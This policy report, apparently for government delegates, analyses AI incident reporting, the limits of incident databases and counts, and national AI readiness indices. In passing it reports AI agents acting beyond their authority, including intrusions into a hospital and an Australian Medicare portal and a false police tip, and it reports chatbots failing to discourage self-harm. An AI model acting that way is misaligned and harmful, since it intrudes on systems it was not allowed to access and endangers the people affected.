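The events of 2026 may give other developers reasons both to withhold reports and to file them quickly. Anthropic's October report prompted a White House reporting demand the same day (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*), and OpenAI's notice to the EU led to formal requests for information. But OpenAI's slow notice to Australia led to a public apology and a government taskforce, and added to the pressure for an Australian AI safety law in 2027.

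### Safe harbour and the people harmed

A **safe harbour** is a legal promise that authorities will not use a report made in good faith against the company or person who filed it, or will limit such use. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early and candid reports. Companies might want this protection because, as Hoefer explains, a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details would help other developers prevent a repeat, but they would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company.

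A safe harbour could protect companies from the people they have harmed, depending on which costs it removes. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company 10, made up of 4 in regulators' fines, 3 in compensation to victims and 3 in lost business, while staying silent costs 8. Waiving the fines lowers the cost of reporting to 6, and waiving the compensation instead lowers it to 7. Either makes reporting cheaper than silence, but waiving the compensation leaves victims uncompensated. A government should therefore start with the fines.

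A safe harbour that shields companies only from fines could still hurt victims if the report stays secret and they never learn they have someone to sue. The law could make protection conditional on promptly telling those affected. It could also protect only the report itself, so that a victim's lawyer could still demand the underlying logs in court. It should not protect deliberate wrongdoing or a company that reports only when it learns that a journalist is about to publish.

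These conditions make the safe harbour less attractive, so some companies would choose not to report. That seems an acceptable trade-off, because a safe harbour generous enough to persuade every company would leave little accountability for any of them.

Immunity from prosecution would probably do little to encourage companies to report in the United States. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal law on computer crime requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted by itself. Companies have more to fear from regulators and civil lawsuits.

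### What made aviation's system work

The usual model for confidential reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

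The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA had NASA receive the reports instead, because NASA had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. The system has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person and send back a slip as proof of the report. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and puts anonymised accounts in a public database.

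The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake in some other way. But it waives the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, the mistake was not deliberate and the person has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

Pilots therefore benefit from reporting and can trust the recipient. The protection is also narrow, since it does not stop passengers from suing an airline. This makes it a useful precedent for a safe harbour that waives fines without affecting compensation claims.

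An AI version of NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation would face some added difficulties. Pilots have a personal reason to report hazards because ignoring one may kill them, but a developer's staff are seldom the ones at risk from its agents. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Pilots usually know when they have made a mistake, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had to search enormous archives to find theirs.

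ASRS would therefore be a better model for near misses than for incidents with victims. An AI version might also work better if engineers could file reports themselves, as pilots do, without waiting for their employer's lawyers to approve them.

*From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, where companies can confidentially report model tampering, voice cloning and other malicious acts. Even if companies use the site, developers might still not report their own failures, since admitting that their agent broke into a hospital is more embarrassing than reporting an attack by someone else. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a system that includes mandatory reporting and an independent outside body to receive reports. Including mandatory reporting makes sense because confidentiality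 alone gives a company no reason to report an incident it expects nobody to discover.

### Making discovery more likely

A fine for failing to report an incident has little effect if nobody discovers the failure. Employees can make discovery more likely by revealing incidents themselves. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an incident and there is an independent 10% chance that an employee will reveal it, the combined chance is 28%. In the starting example, this raises the cost of silence from 8 to 11.2, making it cheaper to report.

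Whistleblower protection makes employees more willing to report incidents. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who knew about something like the Medicare breach might not be protected, because that breach was far from catastrophic. Wider protection would help, but an employee who sees only part of an investigation can misjudge it, and a public leak could expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Letting employees report confidentially to a regulator reduces both problems.

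Independent investigation can uncover incidents as well as explain them. Anthropic found its January intrusion only because it was preparing transcripts for METR. GovAI proposes requiring an outside investigation of any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. Companies may object that this makes reporting more burdensome, which is true if only those that report are investigated. Random checks of logs at every frontier developer would avoid penalising companies for reporting, but they would need skilled staff and strict protection for users' private messages.

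Aviation again offers a way to protect candour while still letting victims sue. US law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a lawsuit for damages, but lets them use its investigators' factual reports. Investigators of AI incidents could separate facts from conclusions in the same way.

Reports from users and victims are most useful when people can see the harm, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and less useful for intrusions by agents. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their system, flagged as spam, and Services Australia did not know its portal had been breached until OpenAI emailed the agency. GovAI's proposal for more reliable ways to trace agents would help. If agents had carried a label naming their developer, the police could have contacted Anthropic in July.

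People who spot a problem also need somewhere to report it, and someone has to read their reports. OpenAI's email about Medicare went to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and staff first saw it about 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Any government could shorten that delay by publishing a round-the-clock contact for AI developers, and a dashboard of national capacity could record whether each government has one.

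## What incident counts can and cannot show

A dashboard's count goes up whenever a company discloses an incident it had kept private, even if nothing new has gone wrong. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI revealed six at once in September 2026 and was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. If that process works, staff will report more issues, and the public count could rise while OpenAI's agents become safer.

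### The count equation

The number of incidents in a database follows from this relation:

**recorded count = E × r × d × s × c + duplicates + false entries**

E is **exposure**, the amount of AI use in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The true rate, r, is the number of incidents per unit of use. d is the chance that somebody detects an incident, s is the chance that somebody who knows about it discloses it, and c is the chance that the database records the disclosure.

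Because the chances multiply, even modest losses at each stage leave few incidents in the database. If the chance of passing each of the three stages is 50%, the database records one incident in eight. Mengesha and colleagues divide the same path into six stages, because somebody must also recognise that AI played a part, keep a record of the event and describe something that fits the database's definition. If 70% of incidents passed each stage, only 12% would reach the database.

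These chances have rarely been measured. Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market scams complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The surveys behind that figure date from 2005 to 2017 and cover fraud of every kind, so victims of AI scams may behave differently. If the figure still held, there would be about 20 victims for every complaint.

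A hypothetical example shows how the equation affects a trend. Hospitals in one country use AI to write consultation notes, and some notes contain errors that harm patients.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with AI notes | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harmful errors per million | 20 | 10 | × ½ |
| Actual harmful errors | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
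| **Recorded incidents** | **20** | **60** | **× 3** |

The count in the last row tripled even though the risk in each consultation halved, because hospitals used the software more and disclosed twice as large a share of its errors. A health minister who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that AI notes had become three times as dangerous. The minister would still have reason to worry, since 100 more patients suffered harm than in the year before.

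Under this equation, the incident count can also stay flat while the error rate rises. If use had stayed at 10 million consultations while the error rate doubled and the recorded share fell to 5%, the database would have shown 20 incidents in both years.

### Robotaxis: a count with a denominator

Self-driving cars in the United States show the same pattern in real data. The federal road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about property damage. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, while the number of reported crashes nearly doubled.

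The mileage is the less reliable part of this calculation. The researchers had no official total for 2025, so they extrapolated from an industry association's estimates and from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. But their estimate would have to be far too high to reverse the result. Assuming the 2024 figure is right, the crash rate fell unless the cars drove less than about 108 million miles in 2025.

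Two other limits matter more for policy. Several companies can report the same crash, so the regulator's count contains some duplicates. The rate also doesn't show how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips, which a government would need to know before deciding whether robotaxis make its roads safer.

### What the OECD found in the news

Few AI systems have a measure of use comparable to miles driven, so most published trends track raw counts. Reports of incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, Booth (2026) reported in *TIME*, and the total for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded that for all of 2024.

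The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) examines the mix of incidents as well as the volume. It groups AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes took a growing share, some attracted attention intermittently, and others declined.

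A topic's share of incident reports can fall even as the number of reports about it rises. If privacy accounts for 30 of 100 reports in one year and 60 of 300 in the next, its share falls from 30% to 20%, but the number of privacy reports doubles. The OECD's themes are therefore a poor guide to which harms are becoming less common, although they are useful for tracking what journalists and their readers are paying attention to.

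In a conference presentation in Singapore in January, the OECD (2026) also reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news remained stable. In November, the OECD wrote more optimistically on its *AIM* page that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

Either version weakens the claim that rising counts prove AI is becoming more dangerous, because the growth of AI news could explain the increase, but neither shows that AI is as safe as before. The denominator counts news events, including product launches and business stories, which may not grow at the same pace as AI use. If AI news and recorded incidents both triple, the share stays the same. Recorded incidents per use, however, would fall by 70% if use grew tenfold and double if use grew by only half.

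Newsrooms also have limited space. If reporters cover only the most striking failures, the share could stay steady while the number of actual incidents climbs.

### News attention and language

California is one of the few places where news-based records can be checked against actual events, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents month by month from January 2019. The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state.

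The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for a delay of up to six months raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also labeled each month with a phase of risk, such as "rapid expansion", once from each series. The two labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

This comparison is a little unfair to the AIID, whose editors are not trying to record every minor collision. Its series also seems to have included Tesla crashes, in which a human was supervising, and a few cases outside California. The exact figures need some caution because Abraham and colleagues describe a period ending in February 2025 but count 85 months, 11 more than that period contains. Even so, nobody could have used the AIID to tell whether collisions in California were rising or falling.

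Attention can change the count by changing what companies look for. In *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, Parekh (2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many may be trivial, but if 1% of 20,000 became separate public records, the AIID would gain 200 incidents, more than it added from May to July 2026.

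Language has a similar effect. Between February and April 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents that the AIID had missed. The largest group of new records that quarter, 22 in all, covered scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media. Nine of them came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and at least seven of those nine dated from 2023 or 2024. A chart arranged by date of entry would show a surge of fake medical advertisements in the region in spring 2026, but the surge would reflect a change in where an editor was searching.

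This is good work by the AIID, and it shows how many incidents may be missing wherever nobody has searched. In September 2026, the language filter on the OECD's monitor offered only Arabic, English, French and German. The monitor may draw on articles in other languages, but a delegate whose national press publishes in Swahili has no simple way to check. She should not read a low count for her country as a sign of safety.

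### Duplicates and doubtful entries

The clearest measure of double counting is still the search for chatbot self-harm cases, where AIM's 77 entries reduced to three cases. That search covered one topic in one country. Lawsuits keep such stories in the news for years, so double counting is probably milder elsewhere.

A single entry can also cover many events or victims. In late November 2026, one AIM entry covered more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, and another covered more than 1,100 deepfakes in Brazil's elections. Mengesha and colleagues found 13 AIID entries on deepfake investment scams for 2024 and 21 for 2025. Their software estimated that between 23 and 970,166 people had lost money in the 2025 cases, a range too wide to support any trend.

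Some entries are not incidents. Of the 20 newest entries on the AIM page on 28 November, 11 were hazards. Six of those recorded warnings or forecasts, including a speech by the Pope about military AI. Another hazard concerned suspected AI cheating in South Korean medical exams, although the health ministry had investigated and found no evidence of it. AIM labelled job cuts at the software company SAP as an incident while SAP was still considering them.

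Twenty entries from two days are a small sample, but these labels stretch the OECD's own definition, because a warning about a danger is not itself an event that could lead to harm. More than half of the entries were not incidents, so a delegate who reported "20 AI incidents this week" from that page would have overstated the count.

Wrong attribution is a subtler problem, because the harm is real and only AI's role in it is in doubt. For example, the Costa Mesa police officer in Incident 1697 of the AI Incident Database used an AI licence-plate reader but also searched confidential police databases, so it is debatable whether he would have done much less harm without the AI.

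### When classifiers disagree

The scores below are Cohen's kappas, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Task | Between people | Between software and people |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling how organisations responded to incidents (Popchanovska and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Finding injuries or damage involving self-driving cars (Mengesha and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Finding harm involving chatbots (Mengesha and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.81 |

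Software did at least as well as people on all three tasks, but some individual results were weaker than the averages. Popchanovska and colleagues' two human annotators had an agreement score of only 0.17 on one rare category, measures against conflicts of interest. On the narrower question of whether a self-driving incident involved the specified harm, Mengesha and colleagues' software had an agreement score of 0.51 with people, compared with 0.80 among the people themselves. Only three or four people rated each topic.

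News reports seem harder to classify than technical ones. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into security categories. Most came from security advisories, which engineers write in fairly standard terms, and 342 were news-style summaries from AIAAIC. According to the study, the counts for the news-style summaries rest on weaker measurement. This is a problem for AIM and the AIID, which depend mostly on journalism.

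Two classifiers can also agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement does not establish accuracy. To correct AIM's count, a researcher would need to know how many real incidents its software discards and how many unrelated events it keeps, but the OECD has published neither figure.

Even a very good filter could produce many false entries, because most AI news is not about harm. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 events AIM's software examines each day are real incidents or hazards, and the software keeps all of them. If it also wrongly keeps 1% of the other 980, it adds about ten false entries. The page would then gain about 30 entries a day, as AIM does, and a third would be false.

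### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues propose replacing the headline count with a precise question in the form "Among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm per year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as mandatory crash reports, are the best evidence. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources, then asks experts for a plausible range, and abstains if even that range is too wide.

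The comparison itself is simple:

**change in harm per use = growth in harm ÷ growth in exposure**

For robotaxis this is 1.9 ÷ 3.3, or about 0.58. The result and the direction of exposure together give one of four labels.

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Comparing incident counts from two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a database catches 10% of incidents in both years, its count grows at the same rate as the actual number of incidents. The share caught seems unlikely to have stayed constant for AI agents in 2026, when several developers started searching their archives and publishing what they found.

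The analyst also states how far off each estimate might be, and a computer draws thousands of possible values within those limits. For robotaxis, 91% of the weight fell on "mitigating". Total harm can grow even when this label applies, as it does for robotaxis, so a dashboard should never print the label without the numbers used to assign it.

The framework's main example, on chatbots and self-harm in the United States, is less convincing. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage the user in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of such responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, and the framework gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%.

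But the researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by OpenAI's own figures for how often its models responded badly. Dividing the harmful conversations by the relevant ones therefore returns OpenAI's figures. Those figures came from deliberately challenging conversations, so they probably overstate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary ones. The researchers also applied them to other companies' chatbots. Newer models may well respond better, but this calculation adds no independent evidence that they do.

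The framework is most useful when it leads to no classification. Mengesha and colleagues also applied it to cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams, and classified none of them. For the cyberattacks, one source showed breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Displaying "unclassifiable" on a dashboard in that case would be more accurate than displaying a trend arrow, and it would help governments see which data to ask for. Each question takes an hour or two to work through, so a small delegation could manage a few before a meeting.

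### Borrowing from public health

Abraham and colleagues start from the way health agencies track a disease when many cases go unreported. Their method corrects the counts for reporting delays, divides them by exposure and uses Google search data to remove the effect of media interest. It then places each type of incident in one of six phases:

1. no evidence that it has occurred;
2. rare;
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls;
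4. endemic (persistently common) and unmitigated;
5. endemic but mitigated;
6. rare and mitigated.

Each phase suggests a response, from simple monitoring at the start to audits and mandatory reporting when incidents are spreading.

This approach failed when tested against California's collision reports. Abraham and colleagues accept this and conclude that statistics alone cannot determine the phase. They recommend that experts who know the technology decide, using the statistics as one input.

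To show that experts could do better, the researchers read the AIID's reports and identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. The last two dates are fairly close to the nearest breaks in the state's collision data, which came in December 2021 and August 2023. But the researchers had already analysed that data, so a fair test would give the news reports to experts who had never seen it.

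There are no official figures on deepfakes to test estimates against. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars (public bookmarks) that software developers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw incident count surged, and stayed high. The finding held under many changes to the model's settings, but every version used the same star counts and news-based incidents, so these checks could not reveal a fault in either.

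The six-phase rules classed deepfakes as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" as the final label because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. Their choice is defensible, but it was a judgment, so delegates who see a phase on a dashboard should be able to read who chose it and why.

The narrower question seems the better basis for a public dashboard, because readers can see each estimate and disagree with it. Expert panels could help with new types of harm, where the numbers are too small to analyse.

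### Which exposure data to collect

An incident rate must divide each harm by a measure of exposure to that harm. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a figure that has barely changed since 2023, so dividing deepfake scams by it would only reproduce the trend in scams. The number of people scammers target would be much more useful, but it is not published. Exposure to different AI harms is also measured in different units, such as miles driven or conversations held, which cannot sensibly be added together, so there can be no single worldwide rate of AI incidents.

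AI agents are a more promising case because their developers hold the logs. Anthropic and OpenAI have searched their own archives, which shows that large companies can count their agents' activity. A useful figure would separate runs by what the agent could access, because an agent that summarises documents offline has little chance of breaking into anything. The company should also state how many runs it searched for incidents, to help readers judge how likely it was to detect them.

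A count of zero incidents is informative if the number of runs checked is reported with it. If a developer thoroughly checked a million comparable runs and found no incidents, the true rate is very probably below three per million. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether a zero reflects a low incident rate or too few runs checked.

### Estimating what the databases miss

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, tag them and release them. Later they catch a second group and count the tags. If they are equally likely to catch every fish, the tagged share of the second catch should roughly equal the share of all the fish that they caught the first time, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. The method is called **capture-recapture**, and in principle it works for two lists of incidents:

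**estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap**

Suppose one database has 400 incidents and another has 300, with 60 in common. The estimated total number of incidents is 400 × 300 ÷ 60, or 2,000. The two databases together contain 640 different incidents, so 1,360 would be missing from both.

The method requires the two lists to be independent, but lists drawn from the same news tend to include and miss the same incidents. A famous incident is likely to appear in both, and one that no journalist covered will probably appear in neither. Suppose the true total is 4,000. Independent lists of these sizes would share about 30 incidents. If common news sources raise the overlap to 60, the formula gives 2,000, half the true total.

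The MIT tracker, which only relabels the AIID's records, is an extreme case. If the AIID held 1,700 incidents and the tracker held 1,600 of them, the formula would estimate a total of 1,700, suggesting that the AIID had missed none.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines aviation accident records from many countries, describes the same problem. Its original design applied capture-recapture to two global accident lists to estimate how many events all the sources had missed. This failed because both lists were already part of the combined dataset, and the paper states that modelling the dependence between them would not fix the problem.

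Other errors push the estimate up. If two databases describe 20 of their 60 shared incidents so differently that nobody matches them, the measured overlap drops to 40 and the estimate rises to 3,000. Databases that specialise in different languages would also share few incidents, which would make the estimate too high. An estimate from AIM and the AIID could therefore serve as a rough minimum only if the incidents were carefully matched and shared news coverage were the main source of error.

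The method would work better with lists that reach the public by separate routes, such as regulators' files and insurance claims. It may also be useful inside companies. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to several incomplete logs of what agents did and sets out six conditions for doing so. The paper uses only synthetic data, so the method's value for real agents is unproven. In either setting, the method can't account for events that had no chance of appearing on any list, such as an intrusion that nobody detected.

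### What a delegate can ask of the counts

| Question | Can public counts answer it now? |
|---|---|
| Has this kind of harm happened anywhere? | Usually, if she reads the record and its sources |
| What is the smallest plausible number of cases? | Often, after she removes duplicates and false entries |
| Which AI harms are journalists covering more? | Yes, from the OECD's themes |
| Do US robotaxis crash less often per mile than a year earlier? | Probably yes, thanks to mandatory reports and estimated mileage |
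| How many people has AI harmed in her country? | No |
| Are AI agents becoming more dangerous per task? | No; she would need the number of runs and a steady rate of disclosure |
| Is her country safer than its neighbour? | No; a better-reported country can look worse |
| Did a new law reduce harm? | Rarely |

Chance also affects incident counts more in small countries. Suppose the delegate finds that her country had two confirmed incidents last year and five this year. If the underlying risk had not changed, seven incidents would still split at least this unevenly in favour of the second year about 23% of the time. She would do better to describe the five cases than to announce a 150% increase.

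The effect of a law is even harder to detect, because laws often change reporting as well as behaviour. Abraham and colleagues tried to measure such effects for deepfakes. They found a large fall in risk after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but no reduction after later government measures such as the EU AI Act. The AIID recorded hardly any deepfake incidents in 2020, so a handful of cases could have produced the fall, although platforms may be better placed than governments to stop deepfakes from spreading. A new reporting duty could succeed completely and still raise the count in its first year.

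## How countries' AI capacity is measured

Even a perfect count of her country's incidents would not show the delegate whether anyone there could investigate the next one. For that she needs capacity data. A dashboard should separate what a country has now from the help meant to improve it, such as money, training and access to computers, because a country can receive a lot of this help and still have nobody able to examine a failed AI system.

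### Five measures of present capacity

Two indices cover most of the world. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) estimates how ready each economy is to adopt AI. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British think tank Oxford Insights, scores how well placed governments are to use AI for the public's benefit. Countries can also assess themselves using UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes figures on internet access. Researchers track the location of the largest AI computing clusters.

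| Measure | Contents | Weights | Coverage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF index | 29 listed indicators in four parts | Each part counts for a quarter | 174 countries | Called annual, but the data are for 2023 |
| Oxford Insights index | 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars | Equal pillars in 2024; not established for 2025 | 195 countries | Yearly; 2025 edition |
| UNESCO's RAM | Questions on law, society, the economy, science and education, and technology | None, because there is no overall score | Countries that take part | A report for each country, with no yearly cycle |
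| ITU connectivity data | Internet use, network coverage and prices | None; the figures stay separate | Worldwide | Yearly |
| Computing clusters | Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | None | Countries with a listed cluster | 2025 figures; cycle not established |

### How the IMF builds its score

The IMF first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

**score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)**

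Suppose the share of people online ranges from 10% in the least connected country to 100% in the most connected. A country with 55% online is 45 points above the minimum in a 90-point range, so it scores 45 ÷ 90, or 0.5. If that country reaches 60% while the least connected country rises to 30%, its score drops to 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43, even though more of its people are online. The score measures a country's position relative to others, so delegates can't conclude from a lower score that the share of its people online has fallen.

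The IMF then averages the indicators within each of four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It averages those four results to get the final score.

This gives some indicators far more weight than others. The infrastructure part has ten indicators, so each counts for 2.5% of the total. The regulation part has two entries in the IMF's list, so each counts for 12.5% if the IMF averages them as listed. One of the two is a World Economic Forum survey of opinions on how well the law adapts to digital business, which would then have as much weight as five infrastructure indicators together. The infrastructure indicators include the number of fixed telephone lines, which puts countries that went straight to mobile phones at a disadvantage.

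The other regulation entry combines government effectiveness with citizens' voice and the accountability of those in power, and is also based on perceptions. Neither entry shows whether a country has an AI law or an authority to enforce it. The index also has no indicator for computing power. These omissions are understandable because the index is meant to judge whether an economy can adopt AI, but they matter a great deal to someone asking who could investigate an incident.

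Missing data are another weakness. Since December 2024 the IMF has left a part of its index blank if fewer than a quarter of that part's indicators are available. Somalia, Uzbekistan and the Maldives are among the countries with no overall score for this reason. A country with three of the ten infrastructure indicators would still get an infrastructure score, which readers would see beside scores based on all ten.

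The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is reliable enough to show large gaps. Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, gives averages of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. The IMF got equivalent results when it combined the indicators by a different statistical method. Small gaps are much less reliable, and the IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, but others still do so. Export Finance Australia's *Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness*, for example, names the top four as Singapore, the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands.

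The scores are also getting old. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, still charted the 2023 figures in an appendix that cites research from 2026. Those figures date from no more than about a year after ChatGPT's public release, and they can't reflect the work of a regulator that opened in 2025.

### Oxford Insights and the effect of weights

Oxford Insights substantially changed its index in 2025. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars and, according to *Data Critique*, a project hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition also covers how well states can direct AI towards long-term public benefit, according to Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026).

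Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking* and Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, describe the six new pillars:

- policy capacity, the state's ability to influence how AI develops and spreads;
- governance, the oversight mechanisms that keep its use safe and responsible;
- AI infrastructure, the technical base;
- public sector adoption, which covers government efforts to test AI on public problems;
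- development and diffusion, the maturity of the country's AI industry;
- resilience, the ability to manage the social, economic and environmental effects.

The scoring method changed between 2024 and 2025, which makes comparisons between the two years doubtful. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* reports that Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised a rise of 16 places, from 76th to 60th. Egypt rose 14 places with a gain of less than two points, from 55.6 to 57.5. Both governments may have improved, but nobody can separate improvement from the effect of the new method without rescoring the 2024 data under the 2025 rules.

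Changing the weights can also reorder countries. In the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, the Philippines ranks 49th with 57.76 points (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*) and Egypt ranks 51st with 57.5 (Middle East AI News, *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*). Egypt scored a perfect 100 on policy capacity and the Philippines 84.5, so giving policy capacity slightly more weight would put Egypt ahead of the Philippines.

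Suppose that Oxford Insights weighted its six pillars equally in 2025, as it did its three in 2024. Egypt's other five pillars must then average 49.0 and those of the Philippines 52.4. If the weight of policy capacity is w, the total is:

**total = w × policy capacity + (1 − w) × average of the other five**

| Weight of policy capacity | Egypt | Philippines | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 52.4 | Philippines |
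| One sixth (equal weights) | 57.5 | 57.8 | Philippines |
| One quarter | 61.8 | 60.4 | Egypt |

Egypt moves ahead of the other country when the weight on policy rises above about 18%, just over one sixth, even though nothing about either country has changed. A reader who thinks policy matters a little more than the other pillars would rank Egypt first, but one who cares mainly about infrastructure would have reason not to.

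### Connections, computers and UNESCO's reports

Reporting figures separately avoids the need to weight them. The ITU's head said at the opening of the Global Dialogue that 2.2 billion people were still offline, IT-Online reported. In a session the next day, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a co-chair said that 5G mobile networks covered 70% of people in Asia-Pacific in 2025 but 12% in Africa. People counted as covered live within reach of a signal but may not be able to afford a phone that uses it, so a dashboard should also show prices and actual use.

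The same co-chair argued that countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure and in which languages they test models. This concern is reasonable, since the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Investment is unlikely to narrow the gap soon, as Africa attracted only 3% of the world's spending on data centres in 2024.

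Figures on computing clusters omit smaller machines and any clusters that their owners keep secret. A cluster's location also doesn't show who can use it. A foreign company might own a large data centre in Kenya and reserve all of it for customers abroad, while a Kenyan university rents what it needs from a provider in Ireland. Regulators can also often investigate without much computing power. To find out why a lender's software rejected certain applicants, a regulator needs the software, the records and someone who understands them far more than a supercomputer.

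UNESCO's RAM provides more local detail because it examines a country's laws and institutions in a written report. Levy Yeyati (2025) notes in *Are we ready for AI?* that the more local detail an assessment captures, the harder it is to compare countries. RAM reports would therefore suit a delegate preparing to talk about one country, but would be hard to turn into a world map.

### Do the indices reward the right things?

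Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, compared seven indices and found an average correlation of only 0.33 between them. India's rank varied by 61 places depending on the index, while the United States' rank varied by four.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the indices cover different things, from research papers to human rights, and different numbers of countries. One covers 36 and another 174, so 30th place means something quite different in each. The IMF and Oxford Insights indices, which delegates are most likely to see, agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93, though this was calculated using an Oxford edition from before the 2025 changes. The correlation is also weak evidence that either index is right, because two indices that both favour rich, well-run states will agree even if they miss the same things.

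The more serious complaint is that governments "invest for the index". Levy Yeyati argues that countries can gain points by publishing strategies, filing patents and opening showcase institutions, while the indices miss useful work in informal businesses or in languages other than English. Saudi Arabia, for instance, officially aims to rank among the top 15 countries in AI. He also reports that several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, with negligible budgets to carry them out, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

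These examples show that governments care about their rank, but not that any government neglected its institutions to rank higher. Showing that would require comparing budgets before and after an index changed its rules, which nobody in this dispute seems to have done.

The 2025 Oxford scores show how far policy capacity can diverge from other capacities. Australia also received 100 for policy capacity, but its government learned of the June 2026 Medicare breach only when OpenAI reported it. The policy capacity pillar was never meant to measure detection, so this incident doesn't make the score wrong, but it does show that a perfect score is not evidence that a government would notice such a breach.

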